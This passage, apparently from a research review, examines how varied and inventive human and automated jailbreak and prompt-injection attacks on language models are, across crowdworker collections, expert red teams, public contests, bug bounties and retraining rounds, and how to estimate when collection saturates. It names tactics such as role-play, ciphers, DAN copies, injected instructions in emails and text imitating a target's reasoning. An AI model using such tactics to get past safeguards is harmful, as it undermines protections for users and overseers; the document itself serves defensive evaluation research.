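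Creo and colleagues also looked for a power law, where the share of cases above a value *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ. When *a* is 2, for example, doubling *x* always leaves a quarter as many cases. Under a power law, a few cases are far larger than the typical one. The researchers tested 36 combinations of measure and conversation type and found no power law. They concluded that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of normal conversation, and that developers therefore don't face an endless arms race. They acknowledged that researchers and other advanced actors might exceed that level.

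### Problems with the ceiling

The sorting method misses polite and disguised attacks, as do the toxicity labels that come with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the researchers reused for that collection. They define a jailbreak as any conversation that ends in harmful content, whatever the user intended, but their sorting rule also requires the user to write something toxic. An attack in cipher would probably score high for complexity, but a toxicity filter that can't decode it would put it in the ordinary group.

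Complex text isn't the same as an ingenious attack, either. A customer might get the bookshop's chatbot to give away a novel's ending by asking, in one short, polite sentence, for other novels whose culprit has the same profession. A long role-play copied from a forum would score as more complex, although the sender invented nothing.

Even with better measures, Cliff's delta would be a poor test for a ceiling, because it reflects typical cases and a ceiling concerns extreme ones. Suppose 14% of jailbreaks were more complex than every ordinary conversation and the other 86% were just like ordinary conversations. Delta would be 0.14, which the researchers would call negligible. The lack of a power law is also weak evidence for a ceiling, since the alternatives they tested (exponential and lognormal distributions) have no upper limit. A type-token ratio can't exceed 1, so it could never follow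 a power law.

The study is good evidence for the narrower point that people who write toxic messages to chatbots mostly use ordinary language. It can't show whether paid workers have the same limits, because none of the six collections came from a crowdworker project like Anthropic's.

### Experienced attackers with more time

A better way to look for the upper limit is to see what people achieve with more time and experience. In 2024, Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended models. Li, Han and colleagues describe the results in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Three of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each with a different defence. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people tried separately for at most 30 minutes each.

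The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the requests against these three defences, while six automated attacks, counted together, succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%. The red-teamers also succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against the fourth model, even though it had resisted every automated attack in its developers' own tests.

Part of this gap exists because people could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. Successful human attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, which is at least twice the roughly six minutes that Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers had. The red-teamers also had a list of tactics that Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial projects, so they didn't have to invent everything themselves.

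Lack of subject knowledge slowed even these experts. In a second experiment, they tried to get answers to 43 biology questions from a model whose developers had tried to remove its dangerous knowledge. None of the experts had technical experience in biosecurity, and they struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. Scale AI removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work, by which time the experts had succeeded on 51.2% of the questions. The defence was also different, so the subject may not be the only reason they were slower. Still, even an imaginative crowdworker who knows no biology and has six minutes is unlikely to do better.

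More recent models are much harder targets. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) hired seven experts through a specialist company to attack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. The experts used prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. They worked for 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one of four models.

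That is 20 strategies an hour and about $52 for each one that worked. Each submission cost about $7, compared with $1.50 to $1.90 for an attack from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The researchers then tried the 386 successful strategies on 42 combinations of a banking task and a harmful goal, and counted a combination as broken if any strategy worked. In a separate calculation, they added attacks from two automated methods.

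| Target model | Broken by people | Broken by people or automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 needs a caveat, because the researchers had instructed that model to act without asking for clarification. In an earlier test with fixed attacks and the standard instructions, no attack on it succeeded. But the spread across the other three models shows how much an attacker's apparent inventiveness depends on the target. The same seven people would seem more than three times as capable if judged only by their results against GPT-5.4 mini as they would if judged only by their results against Claude Opus 4.7.

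*Guarding the Guardrails* reports a challenge in which 48 beginners, all master's students, attacked a small Italian model for two hours each. They succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations, or 13.6%. The seven experts had a similar success rate of 13.3%, but these rates don't show how the two groups compare in skill, because the experts faced far stronger models and the two projects counted successes differently.

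The students relied heavily on familiar ideas. Role-play and fictional settings appeared in 51% of their conversations, and 36 of the 48 students presented at least one request as research or another innocent project. Some copied DAN, the well-known role-play jailbreak. Two hours against a weak model gave them little reason to look for anything new, though limited imagination may also have played a part. No one appears to have given experts and crowdworkers the same target, instructions and number of hours, which would show how much of the difference between them is due to skill.

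### Public competitions

A small team of experts may all miss an idea that one person in a large crowd would have. If one person in 500 would think of a certain tactic, the chance that at least one member of a group of *n* people thinks of it is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. That is 1.4% for seven people, 48% for Anthropic's 324 workers and 98% for 2,000 people. The calculation assumes that everyone takes a full part, which rarely happens, but it shows why a crowd can think of more tactics than any one of its members could.

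Public competitions attract crowds of this size. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early one in which about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts. The models they attacked are now obsolete. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has since run larger contests to attack AI agents. In one, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for $171,800 in prizes, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of harmful behaviour tested.

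Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a smaller contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025. Its 464 entrants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep the agent's reply from revealing it. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 per success, because most entrants in a contest are paid nothing.

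About 50 people, or 11% of the entrants, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. Activity was even more concentrated than in Anthropic's collection, and there were no piece rates. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, but the top 50 succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the others. Persistence explains their total successes at least as well as skill does, although they may also have chosen harder targets.

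A few individuals wrote the most widely applicable attacks. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote every attack in the largest group. These attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three groups also came from one person. If those four people had not entered, the contest might not have produced these attacks.

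The contest's rules also limited what entrants could invent. With the help of language models, the researchers reduced more than 150,000 descriptions of tactics to 27 strategies. *SoK* (2026), a review of prompt-injection attacks, notes that nearly all of these concern how the hidden message is written. This is unsurprising, because the organisers had already chosen where the message would go and what it should make the agent do. A real attacker also has to find a place to hide the message and decide what to steal. Entrants had other advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the conversation so far and knowing the exact action they had to trigger. However, the organisers hid the models' names, which real attackers usually know.

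### Hard targets and stronger attacks

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on the other models in the contest 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much easier target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, in the 2025 contest on 22 models, attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weak ones too.

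These rates are approximate, because an attack often fails when someone repeats it on the same model, and because entrants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. The difference between easy and hard targets is still large enough to matter. Most of Anthropic's paid attacks were on weakly defended models, so we can't tell from them how inventive its workers might have been.

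Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses, attract people willing to work on the hardest targets. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, government red-teamers and academic papers. Most came from experienced people who had attacked the safeguards on released models. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers, and some combined several tactics. These examples show that skilled people write attacks far more elaborate than the typical conversation in Creo and colleagues' data. They don't show how common ciphers are among bounty entries or real attacks, because the researchers chose which jailbreaks to include.

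Whether an attack works also depends on the model it targets. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. A crowdworker who tried an elaborate cipher on a chatbot in 2022 would probably have received nonsense and dropped the idea. An old collection of attacks may therefore lack a tactic because the models of the time were not capable enough for it to work.

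Jailbreaks that added more text tended to make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to attackers. Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Attackers therefore have less reason to keep their attacks simple as models improve.

### People and automated attackers

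In Scale AI's 2024 experiment, people easily beat the automated attacks, but by 2026 the best automated attackers had overtaken people in some tests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. Both sides improved, so GPT-Red had to keep finding better attacks.

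OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. As a baseline, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, wrote one attack per scenario without access to the target and did about as well on average as the human entrants. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could try out drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The comparison uses the average human attack, so it doesn't show that GPT-Red would beat the best entrants. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red didn't cover.

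The improvement from access to the target shows how valuable feedback is. In another experiment, OpenAI had an attacking model make the same number of tries either independently or after seeing the result of each previous attempt. The model succeeded more often when it could learn from its failures, and the advantage grew with the number of tries. The same probably applies to people. If so, crowdworkers who have only four exchanges with a chatbot will look less inventive than people who can study it for a week.

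GPT-Red's most striking tactic was to write text that imitated the target's reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's plan as its own. Human entrants had used the same basic trick in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the contest later that year. Wallace and colleagues say that the idea was new when GPT-Red independently found it. GPT-Red's versions could be more elaborate, but this example doesn't show that it can invent kinds of attack that people can't.

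Automated attackers can also settle on a narrow set of tactics, as one from OpenAI often did when it was trained against a single target. Training against many targets with different strengths produced more variety. Paid projects could test whether this works for people too by giving workers several different models to attack and counting the tactics they use on each.

Other studies have mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, automated attacks added a lot to what people achieved against GPT-5.4 mini but nothing against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. However, the automated methods developed their attacks on weaker models, while the experts worked directly on the strong ones. Zhu and colleagues tested how well jailbreaks got past the filters on three Claude models. An automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of its requests through while barely reducing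 the quality of the answers. The next best jailbreak got 84% through on two of the models and reduced answer quality more.

### If real attackers use AI and paid workers don't

Some real attackers already use one model to write prompts for another, as one influence operation apparently did with ChatGPT. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people use AI to write jailbreaks. A public model may refuse to help, and few attackers will have anything as good as GPT-Red, which OpenAI built for its own testing. But GPT-5.5's results suggest that a general-purpose model can give a beginner attacks about as good as those of an average contest entrant.

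Automation could make real attacks more successful even if it adds no new ideas, because a program can try far more often than a person. Suppose each try is independent and works 0.5% of the time, roughly the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest. The chance of at least one success is then about 10% with 20 tries by hand and about 92% with 500 automated tries. A set of attacks collected from paid crowdworkers could therefore include the same tactic and still make the system look much safer than it is.

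AI can also supply tactics that few people would think of or could carry out by hand. The students in *Guarding the Guardrails* could copy triggers that automated searches had found in earlier research, which took no special skill. These triggers worked in 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%), a higher rate than for any of the seven families of tactics that the students wrote themselves, though the sample is small and the model was weak.

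A paid project that forbids AI measures what people can do unaided, which is a poor guide to what attackers can do with AI's help. Allowing AI would make the attacks more realistic in that respect, but could also make them more alike if most workers ask the same assistant for ideas. A developer could test the effect by giving a random half of the workers an AI assistant and recording how they use it. If both halves use the same tactics but the assisted half succeeds more often, AI is mainly saving time and improving skill. If the assisted half also uses tactics that the other half never tries, a collection of unaided attacks will lack some ideas that real attackers can get from AI.

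## How attacks change from round to round

A developer can collect attacks once, or it can collect them in rounds, retraining the model on the attacks from each round and then having people attack the new version. Real attackers also face a series of versions, because companies keep updating their chatbots. A collection built over several rounds might therefore capture some of how attackers adapt, which a single collection misses. But it might also show little more than how one group of workers adapted to one model.

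### The build, break, fix loop

The 2019 experiment with the offensive-language classifier was built on rounds. Dinan and colleagues adapted the method from "Build it, Break it, Fix it", a scheme for making computer programs more secure. Their version has four steps:

1. **Build.** The researchers trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. **Break.** Crowdworkers wrote messages that the classifier labelled as safe but that they considered unacceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".
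3. **Fix.** The researchers trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments and all the attacks so far.
4. **Repeat.** Crowdworkers attacked again, and their messages now had to get past both the newest classifier and the original.

Several things in this loop push workers towards the same tactics. They all face the same model, so they can all exploit a weakness that one of them finds. They also get the same feedback, and people who see the same failures tend to draw the same lessons. Dinan and colleagues, for example, allowed two tries for each point so that workers could learn where the classifier was weak. Workers who return for another round also bring habits from earlier rounds.

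For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues employed 20 trained annotators to write messages over four rounds that would fool a hate-speech classifier. By the second round, several annotators were reusing a fixed sentence and changing only the group it mentioned. In discussions, they said they wanted to cover many groups and to get as much as possible out of a weakness they had found. They earned £16 an hour, so piece rates can't be the only cause of template attacks like those in Anthropic's collection.

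AI assistants may now make crowdworkers' attacks even more alike. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% had noticed language-model use in text they had collected from crowdworkers. The survey covers free-text tasks in general and doesn't measure how many workers use language models. The problem hardly affected the experiments of 2019 to 2021.

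Retraining the model makes workers' attacks more varied, because old tactics stop working. The effect should be strongest for the most popular tactics, since the model gets the most examples of them. Vidgen and colleagues noted that a classifier easily learns a template once it has many examples of it. A rare tactic may keep working for longer simply because the training data contains few examples of it.

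Retraining the target model between rounds keeps attacks varied only if the retraining is effective. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran a similar loop with a language model as the attacker, rewarded only for success. After 12 rounds, attacks on the same goal were only 61% to 63% as spread out in meaning as at the start, although the spread had increased at first in two of the three runs. The attacker's success rate during training rose from about 4% to 40%, even though the defending model was also learning from successful attacks. The defending model was not keeping up, so the attacker could keep succeeding with a narrower range of attacks. People may behave differently, since they get bored and start with different ideas, but the experiment shows that retraining the target doesn't guarantee varied attacks.

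### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 successful attacks in each of three rounds. Workers could earn up to five points per session. The points did not affect their pay, but they could receive bonuses for good effort. To encourage variety, the researchers suggested a random topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, half the time. They then collected 3,000 more attacks in a different format, in which workers added an offensive reply to an existing conversation.

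| | No classifier to beat | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Replies in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Messages with profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Messages with the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Average length in characters | 48.6 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.6 |

The scores show that the task got much harder, but the language changed less steadily. Most of the drop in profanity came from workers having a classifier to beat, before any retraining on attacks. Between the second and third rounds, the number of messages with profanity fell from 15 to 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Negation, measured by the word "not", rose only in the third round.

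These figures cover only successful attacks, because the collection excluded messages that the classifiers caught. Workers may have kept trying profanity and failing, so the table can't show whether a change came from what workers wrote or from what the classifiers caught.

In the two samples of 100 messages that people read for profanity and negation, 19% of the first-round attacks used figurative language, compared with 11% of the messages written without a classifier to fool. Readers needed knowledge of the world to see why 14% of the attacks and 8% of the other messages were offensive. The goals also differed. Bullying made up 28% of the attacks and 60% of the other messages, while 25% of the attacks and 16% of the other messages targeted a protected group. Because these attacks all came from the first round, they don't show whether any of the differences grew in later rounds.

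There is better evidence that the attacks kept moving away from ordinary offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues had trained a classifier on such messages, and no worker ever had to beat it. Its F1 score was 68.6 on attacks from the first round, 31.8 on the second and 13.7 on the third.

The rise to 2.89 came from the change in format. Workers now faced the classifier from the end of round 3, which had learned only from single messages, and they could write replies that were harmless alone but insulting in context. For instance, if someone says they love to read, a worker might suggest that menus don't count. After the third round, workers evidently still had ways to be offensive but were struggling to find new ones that fit in one self-contained message.

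The size of the rise is uncertain. A score of 2.89 out of 5 means workers succeeded in 58% of the conversations, so at most 58% of their messages could have got past both classifiers, but the paper's appendix gives 76.8%. One of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. Both are well above the corresponding figure for round 3.

### Why some scores are zero

The results for the original classifier and its three successors include several zeros:

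| Source of attacks | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros follow from the way the researchers collected the attacks. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of offensive messages the classifier catches, FP the number of safe messages it flags by mistake, and FN the number of offensive messages it misses. An attack entered the collection only if both the original classifier and the newest one had missed it. For those two classifiers TP is 0, and so is F1. They could be excellent at catching other offensive messages and would still score zero here.

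This makes the improvement between versions look larger than it is. On attacks from the third round, F1 rises from 0 to 59.9 after retraining. But the classifier from the end of round 1, which workers did not have to beat in round 3, scores 32.1 on the same attacks without having trained on any of them. So part of the increase comes from testing a classifier that the workers had not been trying to beat. The score of 32.1 also means that some attacks exploited quirks of one version and might not work for a real attacker facing another.

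The scores that aren't zero by construction show that attacks became harder to learn with each round. When each new classifier was tested on held-out attacks from the round it had just trained on, the score fell from 71.8 in round 1 to 64.4 in round 2 and 59.9 in round 3.

### Twenty rounds with a fixed model for comparison

Three rounds with no comparison group leave many questions unanswered. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds and added two comparison groups. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a given statement follows from it. For example, if the passage says that a man's parents had nine siblings between them, it follows that he had at least nine aunts and uncles.

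The researchers used only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk wrote statements in three groups. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total, and nobody could work in more than one group. Workers who faced a model got a bonus for each statement that fooled it, if other workers agreed on the right answer.

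Workers fooled the fixed model at a fairly constant rate throughout, while the updated model became harder to fool. Since all three groups worked in parallel and at the same time of day, this is good evidence that retraining caused the decline in successful attacks. If workers had lost interest over the 20 rounds, their success against the fixed model should have fallen too.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the statements from the three groups, using samples of equal size:

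| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Statements written against the retrained model were the most varied and complex, and their grammar became more complex from round to round. Grammar in the other two groups barely changed. Some of the extra vocabulary probably comes from length, since the statements in the last column contain about 20% more text than those in the first. The similarity scores are more informative. Statements written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written with no model, which fits the idea that a fixed target leads people to use the same tricks,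 although the gap of 0.7 is small. Statements written against the retrained model were the least alike of the three groups.

All of these measure wording and grammar. Nobody labelled which trick each attack used, so a worker who repeated the same trick in twenty elaborate sentences would have raised most of the scores.

The varied statements also made better training data, but only in the long run. The researchers tested models on about 1,000 statements that experts had written about the same ten passages. For the first four rounds, data from workers who saw no model gave the best results. By round 20, a model trained on the updated-model group's data was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on the no-model group's data, which implies that the no-model version was right about 79% of the time. People scored 93.2%. Each statement from the updated-model group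 cost about twice as much as one written with no model, but Wallace and colleagues still found it better value.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers tested the final models on two established sets of inference problems about other texts. All three did about as well as one another and as the model they had started from. The extra 20 rounds had taught them about the ten passages, or about statements like those the workers wrote, but apparently had not improved their general reasoning.

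### New material in the later rounds

Vidgen and colleagues changed the task in every round, which makes their results harder to interpret but shows the effect new material can have. In the first round, annotators relied on their own creativity. In the second, the researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. After banning templates, the researchers told annotators to take inspiration from real hateful content online in the third round. In the fourth, annotators were told to use forums hostile to an assigned group as inspiration.

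The share of all entries that fooled the classifier was 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%. It looks as though progress stopped after the third round. But the total includes harmless messages that annotators wrote to make the classifier raise a false alarm, and the two kinds behaved differently:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages that got through | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
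| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text attaches some of these percentages to the opposite label, but its counts by type of hate fit the version here.)

Hateful messages fooled the classifier more often in the third round, when annotators started to borrow from real sources, even though the classifier had more training by then. Most of the increase came from subtly hostile messages, which rose from 15% to 24% of the hateful entries. The share of them that fooled the classifier rose from 40.1% to 53.8%, while open threats did so no more often than before. Real material may have given annotators ideas they lacked, but the ban on templates, which took effect in the same round, could also explain the increase. Agreement between reviewers also fell sharply, so more of the "successes" may have been messages whose labels people would dispute.

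Unlike the language-inference models, these classifiers improved on an outside test. Accuracy on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test messages, rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. However, HateCheck tests for much the same weaknesses as those on the list annotators received in the second round. This overlap makes it a less demanding test than texts on new subjects, so it is unclear how well the gains transfer to real users.

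### From classifiers to chatbots

The same mechanism should carry over to chatbots. Workers drop tactics that fail and try others, and retraining changes which tactics fail. But the speed of change may be very different. A classifier gives one of two labels, and the inference task involved only ten passages. A chatbot accepts long conversations about anything and has to stay useful, so its developer can't train it to refuse every message that resembles an attack. Old tactics may therefore keep working for longer. Chatbot attackers can also copy jailbreaks from the internet, an option that workers on the inference task didn't have because nobody publishes tricks for its ten passages.

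Testers for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), who included employees, contract workers and outside specialists, attacked successive versions of the chatbot over several months. For the smallest model, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta also replayed attacks from each exercise on the next version, which resisted about 90% of them. This shows that training fixed many of the known weaknesses, but the testers might have found new ones more slowly even without it.

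OpenAI's bounty experiment covered only one retraining step, but people attacked the old and new versions of GPT-5 Mini within the same study. Workers made more attempts on the new version and still succeeded far less, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. During the retraining, Guo and colleagues generated attacks with a separate model that never learned anything itself but could test its drafts on the current version. Its attacks still became harder as the target improved, because drafts that no longer worked were rejected and revised. Harder attacks in later rounds therefore don't prove that workers have become more skilled.

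Programs attacked programs over several rounds in a 2025 contest described by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Five university teams built automated attackers, and five others defended a coding assistant, improving their systems between tournaments. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote insecure code or helped with something malicious, such as a cyberattack. Adding up the published results for the 5,000 conversations in each tournament gives these totals:

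| Successful attacks | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Help with malicious activity | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Total | 1,554 | 1,615 | 1,217 |

The overall success rate barely changed between the first two tournaments, but different kinds of attacks succeeded. Simple attacks often stopped working, and more of the successes involved insecure code, which the defenders found harder to prevent. This shift is somewhat exaggerated, because the judges looked for malicious help only in conversations where a program had found no insecure code. From the second tournament on, attackers also had 200 practice conversations against each defender, which probably kept the success rate up.

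The organisers tried to prevent convergence by multiplying each attacker's success rate by a diversity score. In the third tournament, one team's diversity score against one defender fell to 60 out of 100, which cut its success rate from 19% to 11.4%. But the diversity score measured overlap in wording, so a team could score highly by paraphrasing a single tactic.

In the contest, the more successful a team's attacks were, the more likely the defenders were to train on them before the next tournament. This could have given teams a reason to hold back their best techniques, which Sahai and colleagues wanted to avoid. Paid workers who expect to return could also be tempted to hold back if they earn bonuses for success, since a trick they reveal in one round may be worthless in the next.

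In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, where the models didn't change, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each of the 13 models rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The entrants showed no sign of tiring or running out of attacks that worked. They may not have had many new ideas, though. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as another success, and entrants could move on to different scenarios when they got stuck.

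### Why success rates fall

A success rate depends on what attackers try as well as on how well each tactic works. If a share *qᵢ* of attempts uses tactic *i*, and that tactic works with probability *aᵢ*, the overall rate is

*s* = Σ *qᵢaᵢ*.

Suppose that 80% of attacks on the bookshop's chatbot use role-play, which works half the time, and 20% are requests in another language, which work 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 48%. Retraining then cuts the success rate of role-play to 5% but doesn't affect the other tactic. If workers keep the same mix of tactics, the overall rate drops to 12%. If they switch to 80% requests in another language and 20% role-play, the overall rate for the same retrained model is 33%.

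A falling rate can mean that the model has become stronger, that workers are tired, that the task format is too narrow or that people have run out of tactics. It can also mean that the model has learned the habits of particular workers. Vidgen and colleagues found signs of this. Their classifier did well on messages from annotators whose other work was in its training data, but its performance "dropped substantially" on messages from annotators it had never seen. Each explanation calls for its own control:

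| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Have some workers attack the original model at the same time | Success falls only on the new model |
| Tired workers | Have newcomers and returning workers attack both models | Returning workers do worse than newcomers on both |
| Model has learned workers' habits | The same | Returning workers do worse only on the new model |
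| Narrow format | Keep the model but change the format | Success rises in the new format |
| Exhausted tactics | Try tactics from logs or forums on the new model | They work where the workers' own tactics fail |

Dinan and colleagues' experiment contains an accidental version of the first control, because every message after the first round also had to get past the original classifier. The catch rates in their appendix imply that 74.3% of messages got past the original in the first round, 75.8% in the second and 83.2% in the third. The share that got past both the original and the newest version fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then 18.3%. Workers still got past the old classifier at least as often as before, so the decline came mainly from retraining. The control is imperfect because people trying to get past a harder classifier will probably write messages that also get past the easier one.

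The switch to conversations then served as a rough format control, and success rose. Together, these results suggest that in 2019 a stronger classifier and a narrow format both mattered, while fatigue probably didn't. They can't rule out that workers were also short of new tactics within the original format, because the experiment had no outside tactics to test against the final classifier.

Running all the controls takes many attacks. A developer needs about 680 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Crowdworkers repeat themselves, so their attempts aren't fully independent and the developer would need more. The developer also has to keep the original model available, and attacks on it will be less useful for training the next version.

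Trying borrowed tactics can show whether workers have missed any, but a failure is hard to interpret. The model may already have learned to resist those tactics, or the people who tried them may have used them badly. Even a low success rate after many rounds may be temporary. When OpenAI later trained an attacking model against its retrained version of GPT-5 Mini, which it kept fixed, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. To decide whether further collection is worthwhile, a developer also has to count how many new tactics are still appearing, which requires separate statistical tests.

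## When collection stops finding new attacks

Crowdworkers who keep attacking the same chatbot come up with fewer and fewer new tactics. Collection reaches saturation when further attacks yield almost no new tactics, and a developer then has good reason to stop paying for similar attacks. Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species a sample has missed, and a developer can use them to judge how close a group of workers is to saturation. These methods can't show whether real attackers would use tactics that the workers wouldn't.

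### Estimating what workers haven't written yet

A discovery curve plots the number of different tactics found against the number of attacks collected. It climbs steeply at first and flattens as workers start to repeat themselves. It is risky to judge by eye whether the curve has levelled off. As Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) explain in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, the curve approaches its limit very slowly when many species (here, tactics) are rare.

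A better method is to count the tactics that appear only once. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). Suppose a collection contains *n* attacks, each with one tactic, and *f*₁ tactics appear exactly once. Take out one attack and check whether its tactic appears among the others. It will be missing only if that attack was the sole example. Over all *n* attacks this happens *f*₁ times, so *f*₁/*n* is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next attack will use a new tactic. The remainder,

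1 − *f*₁/*n*,

is the Good–Turing estimate of sample coverage, the share of the workers' future attacks whose tactics are already in the collection. (Coverage without "sample" still means the share of real attacks.)

*On species richness and rarefaction* derives the estimate more formally. If tactic *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the workers' attacks, the expected number of tactics that appear exactly once among *n* attacks is Σ *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an attack uses a tactic that none of the other *n* − 1 attacks use.

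The Chao1 formula estimates how many tactics exist in total. It also uses *f*₂, the number of tactics that appear exactly twice. If workers have found *S* tactics so far, the estimated total is

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

To derive this estimate, suppose that all tactics are equally common and that each appears λ times on average in a collection of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, the number of tactics seen once (*f*₁) should be λ times the number unseen, and the number seen twice (*f*₂) should be λ/2 times the number seen once. The second ratio gives λ = 2*f*₂/*f*₁, so the number unseen is *f*₁/λ, or *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). In practice some tactics are much rarer than others, which usually makes the true total higher, so statisticians treat Chao1 as a minimum.

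Suppose crowdworkers have made 1,000 attacks on the bookshop's chatbot using 120 tactics, of which 30 appear once and 15 appear twice. Sample coverage is 1 − 30/1,000, or 97%. Chao1 gives 120 + 30²/(2 × 15), or 150 tactics. The workers have found at most about 80% of the tactics they might use, but the 30 missing tactics would make up only 3% of their attacks, or about one attack in 1,000 each.

A related formula predicts what more money would buy. If *f*₀ is the estimated number of missing tactics, another *m* attacks should bring

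*f*₀[1 − (1 − *f*₁ / (*nf*₀ + *f*₁))ᵐ]

new ones. For another 1,000 attacks, that is about 19. At the $1.50 to $1.90 per attack that Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk, each new tactic would cost about $80 to $100, compared with $13 to $16 for each of the first 120. The formula is reliable only up to about twice the original sample size.

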